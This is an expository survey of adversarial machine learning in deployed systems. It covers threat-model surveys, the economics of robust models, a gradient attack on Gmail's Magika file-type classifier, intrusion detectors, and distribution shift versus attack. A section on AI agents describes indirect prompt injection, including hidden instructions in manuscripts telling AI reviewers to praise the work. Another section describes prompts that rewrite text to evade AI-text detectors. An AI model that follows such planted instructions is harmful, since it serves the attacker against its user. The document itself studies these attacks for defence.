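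This arrangement works against spam because very few people respond to any one advertisement, so a spammer has to post a great many, which usually requires automation. A spammer who posts slowly and carefully imitates a normal user is harder to catch but earns little, and Facebook can tolerate missing a few of these. The argument does not extend to an attacker who needs only one success, such as a harasser posting a compromising photograph of a particular person. That attacker can behave like an ordinary user, so the first three layers may not flag the post, leaving only the image classifier.

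### What practitioners report

Surveys suggest that companies give these attacks low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about adversarial machine learning and worried mainly about tampering with training data. Practitioners in a 2022 survey, when asked about countermeasures, generally asked why they should bother. These answers are weak evidence of the actual risk, since people who have never considered an attack are unlikely to have looked for one. A 2021 study of mobile apps found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models, which would make white-box knowledge easy to obtain.

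In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access. In 4.1% of cases, outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as white-box attacks require. The figure rises to 34.6% for attacks that do not need the model.

Outsiders could send no queries to 36.5% of the systems, fewer than 100 to about 16%, and an unlimited number to another 16% or so. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published black-box attacks compared by Grosse and colleagues need. Such attacks would also work on the roughly 24% of systems with a higher limit or no limit. The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through social media and personal contacts, and about a fifth skipped the question about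 queries. The survey also measured opportunity rather than motive, so these figures are not estimates of how many systems face a realistic threat.

### The cost of attack and defence

In July 2022, employees of the security company Sophos argued publicly with Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, about whether adversarial examples deserve priority. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable signature, not computing an adversarial example. He predicted that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. Biggio agreed that a full antivirus product is harder to evade than a single model, but defended the research as a way to find weak designs and make attacks more expensive.

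Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides had different attackers in mind. A company like Sophos worries about attacks on many customers at once, whereas researchers often assume a subtle attacker with one target. An attack that is a low priority for the company can still be a serious risk to its customers, because their incentives can differ. If a detector misses ransomware and a customer pays the ransom, the contract often protects the detector's developer from liability, and the developer may even earn a fee for helping with the recovery.

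Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation of when a robust model is worth having. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by switching to a robust model. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

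z = p × A

If an undefended model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well overall. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model, especially given the extra cost of training.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which they admit is unrealistic. If an error caused by an attacker costs r times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

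z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

The robust model in the example can lose 8.7 points instead of 0.95 when r = 10, and almost 48 when r = 100. A bank might well face such a ratio, since an honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster will move the money abroad.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of existing defences, which do not withstand every attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. On the RobustBench figures given earlier, the top model has clean accuracy 1.1 points lower than an ordinary model and withstands 73.71% of attacks. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth using only when more than about 1.5% of inputs come from attackers. But the two models differed in design and training data, and the 1.5% figure holds only for attackers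 who stay within the norm limit, which few of the attackers described so far have any reason to do.

### A gradient attack on Gmail's malware detection

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that gradient attacks can threaten a real product. The researchers worked with Google and had advance permission from the Gmail team. They accept that attacking a model is rarely the easiest way to achieve a real goal, but argue that Gmail was an exception.

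Gmail scans attachments in stages because scanning every one thoroughly would be too slow and expensive. A fast check first looks for known malware. Programs that identify file types then send the attachment to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF files. One of these programs is Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF may go to a scanner not designed to recognise it, in which case the attacker would not have to fool the PDF scanner.

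Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could compute its gradients. Nasr and colleagues used the gradients to choose which bytes to change. They first tested 1,130 files of 113 types without requiring that the files still open, and changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then tested seven common file types and made only changes that kept the files working. Changing up to 13 bytes succeeded 90% of the time, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

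These figures are for Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated an attack on Gmail's full defences with a single malicious PDF, sent to their own account. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, and they had to remove its extension because Gmail appeared to send anything labelled as a PDF straight to the PDF scanner. A file without an extension is also less likely to open properly on the victim's computer. The demonstration therefore shows that the weakness was real, but not that 90% of malware could have got through.

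To fix this, Google replaced the public version of Magika in Gmail with a private one. Nasr and colleagues trained the private version on input scrambled with one round of a standard encryption method, using a secret key. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes fooled it only about 20% of the time, and the scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Retraining the network from a different random start would not have been enough on its own, because attacks computed on one such copy fooled another 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. An attacker could improve on this by training several copies and fooling them all at once.

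The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it is not a real limit on an attacker. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors can change as many bytes as they like, as long as the program still works. The new defence also depends on the key staying secret, and an attacker who can send very many queries might still defeat it. The defence still achieves their stated aim of making Magika strong enough that it is no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

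The Gmail case met the five conditions unusually well. The attacker had a full copy of the model, could test files in private and avoid the harder task of fooling a specialised scanner. Packing might still have taken less effort, but Nasr and colleagues did not compare the two methods. They also report no evidence that criminals had used the attack.

### Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector looks for malicious activity in an organisation's network traffic. Determined attackers try to evade it, but it is a much less promising target for gradient attacks than Gmail was. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give several reasons. The detector sends its alerts to the organisation's own staff, so an outsider gets no feedback to learn from. An attacker with enough access to read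 the alerts could use trial and error, and would hardly need gradients.

The input is also difficult to manipulate. The detector classifies features computed from the traffic, such as the length of packets, the time between them and the protocol. An attacker usually does not know which features the detector uses and can influence them only indirectly, by changing the traffic. Some features depend on how the target computer replies. Others are linked, so an attacker cannot lengthen a connection while also shortening all the gaps between its packets. The altered traffic must still reach its destination and carry out the attack.

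elShehaby and Matrawy identify three approaches that might work in practice, each with a drawback. An attacker can add random padding to packets without any knowledge of the detector, but this sometimes makes the traffic easier to detect. They can watch for indirect signs such as response times, but these are unreliable and take a long time to collect. Or they can train a substitute detector on similar traffic, though the study that demonstrated this assumed access to half of the target's training data.

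Frequent retraining may also make attacks harder. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three types of detector on a public dataset of network traffic and attacked them with full knowledge of their gradients, which sharply reduced the accuracy of all three. They then retrained the detectors on newer traffic, without adversarial examples, and repeated the attack with gradients one or two days old. All three detectors were again more than 90% accurate.

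This small experiment covered three days of data from 2018, and the attackers did not try to anticipate the retraining. In the Gmail study, attacks did carry over between separately trained copies of a network, particularly when the attacker had optimised them against several copies at once. Retraining probably makes an attack harder, but relying on it alone would be unwise. The lack of feedback and the difficulty of controlling the input are stronger reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are a realistic threat to intrusion detectors.

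### How far the economic argument can be trusted

One objection to the field evidence is that a lack of reports proves little, since companies may not disclose attacks and a successful evasion may go unnoticed or look like an ordinary error. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier study in which practitioners did report evasion attacks, so such incidents exist outside public databases. Confident errors are especially hard to notice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports an experiment with about 2,200 configurations of intrusion detectors, in which gradient attacks on deeper networks succeeded more often and barely reduced the networks' confidence. If phishing detectors behave the same way, a search limited to uncertain cases would miss the most effective attacks.

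The objection weakens the claim that nobody uses gradients more than it weakens the claim that most attackers don't need them. The second claim rests on the tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues observed and on the results of the two contests. The winners of the malware contest used a simple, known technique, which worked even against a detector whose designers expected an attack. The winners of the phishing contest made sophisticated changes to the pages' code, but relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than on gradients.

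Attackers also adapt to defences, so a phisher who blurs logos today will try something else once blurring stops working. It makes sense for defenders to deal with the easiest attacks first, but this makes more sophisticated attacks relatively more attractive. Gmail's specialised scanners, for example, were hard enough to fool that the file-type program became the better target. Defenders can then strengthen that component too, as Google did, if they discover the weakness before an attacker does.

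The most serious challenge to the economic argument is that AI models can now do much of the engineering work it assumes is expensive. Berlin's case rested on the cost of building a tool that generates varied attacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

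That review concerned flaws in software rather than adversarial examples, so it supports the argument only indirectly. Easier engineering also helps attackers who blur logos or pack malware, and defenders who need to test and retrain their models. Gradient attacks will become common only if the effort they require falls relative to the alternatives. This seems most likely where the main obstacle is expertise, as in the phishing contest, and least likely where it is access, as with intrusion detectors. A 2022 argument about what attackers have the resources to do is a poor guide to what they can do in 2026.

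### Text that AI agents read

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks for a user, such as reading email, searching the web or changing files. These tasks require it to read text that other people wrote, and someone can plant instructions in that text, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The NIST taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection. It is a test-time attack, and the planted text is an adversarial example in the broad sense.

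The attack can meet the five conditions more easily than most attacks on image classifiers can. The attacker may gain whatever the agent has access to, such as private messages or the ability to make a payment. People often use agents to avoid reading everything themselves, so the agent may act without human review. Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can create a possible input, and can often practise on a publicly available agent. Planted instructions can be written in ordinary language, so the attacker may need neither gradients nor much technical skill.

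There is some evidence of people doing this for their own benefit. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions in research manuscripts that told any AI model reading them to give a favourable review. The text was invisible to someone reading the page normally, and the authors stood to gain if a reviewer passed the work to a model. As with the phishing pages, the method was crude and required little effort. The possible damage is greater when a model can act on what it reads, because a successful attack can then cause an unwanted action as well as a wrong answer.

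## How natural distribution shift differs from adversarial change

The phishing detector described above made errors on both redesigned and blurred company logos. Companies redesign their logos without thinking about phishing detectors, whereas phishers blur logos to evade detection. This distinction can be stated exactly in mathematical terms and has measurable consequences, although some important cases fall between the two kinds of change.

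### Two definitions

Let P be the distribution of the training data, and let R_Q(f) be the average loss of a classifier f on inputs and labels drawn from a distribution Q. Developers ordinarily train f to make R_P(f) small. Under natural distribution shift, the deployed model's data come from some other distribution Q, so its average loss is R_Q(f). The developer may not know Q in advance, but Q does not depend on f, so a different model would have received the same inputs.

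An attacker has a set U of distributions that they could bring about, and picks the worst one after seeing the model. The average loss is then

max over Q in U of R_Q(f)

The Q that achieves this maximum usually changes when f changes. A developer can handle a natural shift by collecting data from Q and retraining, but retraining against an attacker only leads to a new Q.

The phrase "distribution shift" can also refer to a shift that an adversary chooses. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) defines a norm-bounded adversary and a "distribution shift" adversary, and both choose their changes after seeing the model.

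A developer who wants the best possible result against the worst Q has to solve

min over f of max over Q in U of R_Q(f)

This is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". Nobody sets demand to harm the newsvendor, so the maximisation is a precaution against a distribution that is unknown but fixed. When there is a real attacker, the same maximisation is a prediction of what the attacker will do.

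A guarantee against the worst Q in U therefore also covers every natural shift in U. It may greatly overestimate the loss under those shifts, since the loss under a Q that no adversary chose can be far below the maximum. It gives no bound for natural shifts outside U.

### The norm ball as a special case

The norm-bounded threat model follows from one choice of U. If two distributions are pictured as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance between them measures how far the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. The most common version uses the average distance moved, while another, written W∞, uses the largest distance any of the earth must move.

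Suppose the attacker may choose any Q with W∞ distance at most ε from P, and each input keeps its label when it moves. Every input may then move by at most ε, and moving one input does not restrict what the attacker can do with another. The attacker does best by moving each input to its own worst position, so

max over Q of R_Q(f) = average over (x, y) from P of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f; x + δ, y)]

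The right-hand side is the average loss against a norm-bounded attacker, which adversarial training is meant to minimise. *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) describes the same connection, treating adversarial training as the dual of distributionally robust optimisation with the W∞ distance.

An attacker has more freedom when the limit applies to the average movement across all pictures rather than to each picture. Suppose every picture is exactly 1 away from the nearest error. If no picture may move more than 0.5, the attacker cannot cause any errors. If only the average is limited to 0.5, the attacker can move half of the pictures by 1 and leave the rest alone, which reduces accuracy to 50%.

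Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a guarantee for this second kind of limit. Their model adds random noise to each input before classifying it. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for every number in the picture. If the inputs then move by an average Euclidean distance of at most ε, accuracy can fall by no more than

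2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. For an average movement of 0.4σ, the largest possible fall is about 16 percentage points. The proof does not depend on what caused the shift, so the guarantee applies equally to a change in the weather and to an attack.

However, many natural shifts are too large for a Euclidean limit to be useful. A slight change in the colour of the light alters nearly every pixel value in a photograph. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues therefore measure distance by the amount of recolouring instead of the size of the pixel changes. This works when the developer can describe the shift in advance, but nobody has a formula for some shifts, such as the difference between one city's streets and another's.

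### Accuracy on the line

Natural shifts have a regularity that the definitions alone do not suggest. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on shifted data. When they plotted each model's two accuracies against each other, the points often fell close to a straight line, provided that they stretched the axes near 0% and 100%.

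The line sometimes fit almost perfectly. It accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new pictures for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later reproduction of it, and 98.4% for satellite photographs taken in later years than the training data. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same lines as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved a model along its line but not off it.

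A model that does better on new data may therefore simply be a better model, with no special ability to cope with change. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate the two:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − accuracy that the line predicts from the old data

In their example, model A scores 80% on the old data and 75% on the new, while model B scores 90% and 76%. To complete the example, suppose that the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, so the line predicts 66.7%. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, which become 4.5 to 1, so the line predicts 81.8%. Model A then has an effective robustness of 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points, and model B has 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

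Model B is still one point more accurate on the new data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new data when a developer modifies a model. If model A were a modified version of model B, the modification would have raised effective robustness by 14.1 points but lowered accuracy on the new data by one point.

Effective robustness also depends on what counts as the old data. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group seemed more robust when the old data came from the other group's training source, because it then did worse on the old data and the line predicted lower accuracy on the new data. Shi and colleagues recommend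 predicting the new accuracy from accuracy on both old test sets at once, which removed most of the apparent differences.

### Why an attacker can break the line

Miller and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why a line might appear. Each of two classes forms a round cloud of points in d dimensions with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the simplest shift, the centres of the two clouds move a distance β in opposite directions along a randomly chosen axis. Only the part of this movement perpendicular to the boundary affects accuracy. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to any boundary fixed beforehand, so the shift hardly affects accuracy.

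For d = 3,072, the size of a small colour picture, and β = σ, the theorem implies that a classifier with 80% accuracy before the shift will, with at least 95% probability, have between about 78.6% and 81.3% accuracy after it. An adversary who knows the classifier can instead direct a shift of the same size entirely toward its boundary, which reduces accuracy to about 44%. A second classifier that also started at 80% may have a boundary at a different angle and lose much less accuracy, in which case the two classifiers no longer lie on one line.

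This is why the theorem requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly non-linear if an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models. The ordinary and defended models in the benchmark described earlier are an extreme case, with similar clean accuracy but very different robust accuracy.

Models that answer questions about text show a milder version of the effect. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took more than 100 models built for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on new questions they had written about other kinds of text. Average scores, based on how many words an answer shared with the correct one, fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on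 Amazon reviews. A model's SQuAD score still predicted its new score well, with R² between 0.89 and 0.97.

They then tried an attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. Each question had up to five such sentences, and the attack used the one that gave the model its lowest score. R² fell to about 0.72. In a second version, the attack picked one of the sentences at random, and R² was 0.79, still lower than for any of the natural shifts. Most of the extra scatter therefore seems to come from the kind of alteration, and only a little from choosing the worst sentence for each model.

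A poor fit can also occur without an attacker. In the 2021 study, models that detected cancer in tissue samples with 95% accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital, where staining and imaging practices differed. Simple random noise also gave a poor fit on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.44), but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images. A shift that doesn't depend on the model is more likely to produce a linear fit, but its other properties matter too.

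### The case for kinship

An attack can be seen as the worst case of distribution shift, and both may cause failures for the same reason. Classifiers often rely on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A classifier might recognise cows partly by the grass behind them. The grass may be missing because someone photographed a cow on a beach, or because an attacker removed it. If this account is right, a model that fails on slightly unfamiliar data will always have errors that an attacker can find, and tiny pixel changes are only one way to do so.

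Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the connection precise for random noise. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n numbers in a correctly classified image, and define μ as the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies. They want to find how far a typical noisy copy is from the nearest image the model misclassifies.

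Suppose first that the errors fill all the space beyond a flat boundary at distance D from the original picture. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of copies that cross is therefore μ = 1 − Φ(D/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Solving for D gives D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33, so D is about 2.33σ. Half of the noisy copies are closer to the boundary than the original and half are further away, so the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is also about 2.33σ.

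Real error regions are not flat, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a flat boundary is the best case. For any other error region with the same μ, the median noisy copy is at least as close to an error. For every possible model, therefore,

median distance to an error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical Euclidean length of σ√n, or about 39. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. An attacker who starts from one of these can cause an error with a change about 170 times smaller than the noise. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the noise has a length of about 5.5 and the ratio is about 24. The 0.23 bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the length of the noise does, so designed changes are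 smaller relative to the noise in larger pictures.

Reducing the error rate raises the bound surprisingly little. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% raises it only from 2.33σ to 3.09σ, and doubling it to 4.65σ would require fewer than two errors in a million. In 2018, *Adversarial Spheres* linked ordinary test error to the distance from the nearest error for artificial data arranged on spheres. Ford and colleagues later brought the argument closer to real images.

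Their theorem concerns pictures that are already noisy. For clean pictures they relied on experiments, in which the nearest errors they could find were at roughly the distances a flat boundary would imply. An ImageNet model, for example, misclassified 0.1% of copies of a panda photograph with noise of σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting the poodle label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, so the estimate for one label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

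Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that later attacks had broken. None improved accuracy on noisy pictures, so their designers could have seen a warning sign in a quick test with random noise. Ford and colleagues also found that a model can be fragile when nobody is attacking it. A model trained on noisy pictures was 57% accurate on a set of very noisy ones, but only 10% accurate on the same set after ordinary JPEG compression, a change people can hardly see.

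These results are strong evidence that attacks and random noise expose the same errors, but weaker evidence that attacks and natural shifts do. Noise is a synthetic corruption, and Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between models' robustness to norm-bounded attacks and their effective robustness on the second ImageNet collection. Adversarial examples also have sources other than errors in noise. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses results that apply even to classifiers with no ordinary test error, where adversarial examples exist because inputs from different classes lie close together.

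Even if errors under natural shift and adversarial errors had a common cause, adversarial robustness would be harder to measure. A few thousand random samples are enough to estimate the error rate in noise or under a fixed distribution Q, but known attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Malware that changes because of the detector

The definitions suggest a practical test, which is to ask whether the same inputs would have arrived if the defender had deployed a different model. A change of season would clearly have produced the same inputs, a gradient attack clearly would not, and malware falls somewhere in between.

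Concept drift is change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in how those data relate to the labels. A malware detector trained in January will receive different programs in June. Some will differ because programmers have moved to new tools or criminals have found new targets, which would have happened with any detector. Others will differ because malware writers kept altering them until the detector stopped flagging them. This second kind of change is adversary-driven concept drift, and a graph of monthly accuracy would not distinguish it from the first.

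Whether a change counts as adversarial can also depend on whose detector is being considered. If an author alters a program to get past one company's detector, the altered program is an attack on that detector. For a second company, it is closer to a natural shift, since the author would have made the same changes whatever detector that company used. The program may still evade the second detector, because errors often carry over from one model to another.

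Retraining a malware detector each month helps only until malware writers respond to the new version. Training a detector on older malware and testing it on newer malware measures how well it handles changes made in response to earlier detectors, but not how malware writers will respond to this one, because they have not yet seen it.

Statistical monitoring can't tell natural shift from an attack either. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, detect attacks on image classifiers by comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones and raising an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. They report that this can work with as few as ten inputs, and they can set the false-alarm rate in advance. However, the test only checks whether the two distributions are equal. As they acknowledge, a harmless shift can also set it off, so the false-alarm rate holds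 only while clean inputs keep coming from the original distribution.

### Text rewritten to evade AI-text detectors

Detectors of AI-written text face attacks and natural shifts at the same time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, studied both, mostly with abstracts of scientific papers. For the attack, they searched automatically for a prompt that would make a language model rewrite text to evade a particular detector. The commercial detector Pangram caught 96.0% of ordinary AI-written text but only 27.0% of the rewritten text.

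A change that nobody intended as an attack reduced detection almost as much. After OpenAI released GPT 5.4, Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's output as written or assisted by AI, although it had detected output from older models nearly perfectly. Human writing also changes. A different detection method, trained on abstracts from 2010, estimated that AI had written 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020, although the true figure was probably close to zero.

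By the test above, the new model and the change in human writing are natural shifts, while the rewritten text is an attack. They could not have been told apart by how badly the detector failed. The distinction matters more when Pangram's developers respond. If they retrain on GPT 5.4's output, that output will not change in response, but a person with a rewriting tool can search for a new prompt that evades the retrained detector.

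Ren and colleagues propose to reverse the order in which attacker and detector act, so that the detector adapts after the attacker has committed to a text. Their detector waits for a batch of unlabelled texts to arrive, then retrains itself to find a boundary that keeps known human writing on one side and puts as much of the new batch as possible on the other. This approach caught 93.3% of the rewritten texts that Pangram mostly missed.

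The method depends on receiving enough texts at once and on the rewritten texts resembling each other. It also assumes that human and AI writing remain distinguishable. If the two distributions overlapped completely, no detector could do better than guessing, regardless of whether the attacker or the detector moved last.

### The adversarial photographer

Whether a picture has been altered is separate from whether someone chose it to make a model fail. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes an adversarial photographer, who looks for scenes and viewpoints that a classifier gets wrong but does not alter the pictures. He credits the idea to *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which set up a contest for classifiers that tell birds from bicycles. The photographer's pictures are natural under Taori and colleagues' definition because nobody has modified them,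 but they are also adversarial examples in the broad sense because someone chose them to cause an error.

| | Chosen without regard to the model | Chosen against the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaltered pictures** | A second collection of ImageNet photographs | The adversarial photographer's pictures |
| **Altered pictures** | Artificial fog, blur or noise | Norm-bounded attacks |

Some tests that researchers call natural belong in the right-hand column. In one that Taori and colleagues use, evaluators take a video frame and the frames just before and after it, which look almost identical to the human eye. They then score each model on whichever of these frames it handles worst. Every frame is ordinary video, but the choice of frame depends on the model.

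ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, is a more complicated case. Its creators downloaded many labelled pictures and kept only those that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified. Because of this selection, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ordinary ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

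The pictures were chosen to fool ResNet-50, but for any later model they are a fixed set that its developers can work on. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in language processing. Swag, a language test, excluded questions that existing models could easily answer, and the best model at publication scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. Developers could not make that kind of progress if a photographer kept taking pictures to fool each new model, because the test would change whenever the model did.

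## The argument that robustness matters mainly where inputs change naturally

Almost every deployed model meets unfamiliar inputs sooner or later, whereas only some models attract an attacker. This contrast underlies an argument about where work on robustness should go:

1. Few deployments face an attacker who needs to make small changes to a given input.
2. All deployments face natural change.
3. Defences against small changes reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.
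4. Effort should therefore go first to natural change.

Published work supports some version of each premise, but different researchers hold different premises, and their conclusions are narrower than the fourth step.

### Who holds which premise

Gilmer and colleagues accept the first premise because they looked for a product whose attackers would need to make indistinguishable changes and found none. Raff and colleagues make the related argument that most real-world applications may not immediately need a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because the company can reduce the risk in another way, such as requiring a credit card to submit inputs. For an average company, they still rate black-box and grey-box evasion as realistic, but they rate white-box evasion as impractical. They base these ratings partly on their own judgement and partly on tests in which attackers with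 imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) come closest to the second premise in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, where they call natural shifts, such as changes in lighting or weather, "arguably more common" in safety-critical uses than norm-bounded changes. "Arguably" is fair, since it is hard to measure how often deployed systems encounter either. The premise as stated above is also too strong, because the images from a camera that inspects identical bottles under fixed lighting may change very little for years. The premise is plainly true for a self-driving car, though. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them, and an experiment in which moving one object around a picture sometimes made a detector miss other objects.

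On the third premise, Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defences increased the error rate on unaltered test inputs. Raff and colleagues suggest this might happen because an ordinary model uses many weak correlations that help it predict the label but that an attacker can alter, and a robust model uses fewer of them. The loss of accuracy varies a great deal between defences. Raff and colleagues also say that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. This seems high for common methods, since a ten-step attack on each training input multiplies the gradient computations by about eleven, which is still a large increase.

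Robey and colleagues come closest to concluding that robustness matters mainly where inputs change naturally. They propose a "paradigm shift" from norm-bounded robustness to training on models of natural variation, which are programs that alter a picture as snow or poor light would. But they accept that adversarial training can protect against artificial tampering, and object only that it doesn't protect similarly against other changes. Gilmer and colleagues want security researchers to study more realistic attackers, and Raff and colleagues want companies to improve the system around the model. None of these proposals implies that attackers matter less than natural changes.

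### From the premises to the conclusion

The first premise concerns attackers who need to keep their changes small, but spammers and pirates of sports broadcasts do not need to. The premises therefore give no reason to neglect attacks that already occur. The first and third premises together support the narrower conclusion that a company should rarely pay for norm-bounded robustness as a security measure.

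Where effort should go depends not only on how often errors occur but also on how much harm each one does and how much progress further work is likely to bring. Slow progress on adversarial robustness makes the argument stronger than its premises suggest. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, estimates in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field has produced more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. In 2020, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising steadily enough to reach about 90% within a few years, but it levelled off, and the best figure on RobustBench is 73.71%. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* similarly describes adversarial robustness as having received a lot of attention but made only modest progress.

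If another year of work on small changes would achieve little, even someone who worries about attackers might prefer to work on something else. But robustness to natural change is not obviously easier to achieve. Most of the models Miller and colleagues tested lay close to a single line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data, so their developers had improved accuracy on shifted data mainly by improving accuracy in general. Robey and colleagues report large improvements for particular changes, but their method requires a model of the change or data from which to learn one.

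### Driverless cars in construction zones

Serious failures can happen without an attacker. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. A video also showed one of them trying to get past a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic. The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt of the year.

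These events fit the second premise, but they don't show what went wrong inside the cars. The software may have failed to recognise the closures, or recognised them but planned a bad route. Only the first would be a classification error, and even that might not involve distribution shift, since Waymo's training data could have included many construction zones.

The case also shows that average performance is a limited measure of safety. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The regulator acted anyway, because the cars kept making the same kind of mistake. An error that recurs whenever a certain situation arises can be a serious problem even if the situation is rare and nobody causes it on purpose.

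### The test set attack

A loss of clean accuracy also matters for security because it makes the test set attack easier. In this attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that most papers on norm-bounded defences let the attacker see the test data, so those papers' rules already permit this attack.

Suppose an undefended model A classifies 95% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a defended model B classifies 87% correctly. If a model errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, the chance that it classifies n random ones all correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. An attacker who submits random ordinary inputs needs 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of causing an error in model A, but only five for model B. If the system bans users after one failed attempt, the attacker's chance of success is 5% against model A and 13% against model B,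 so by this measure the defence has made the system less secure.

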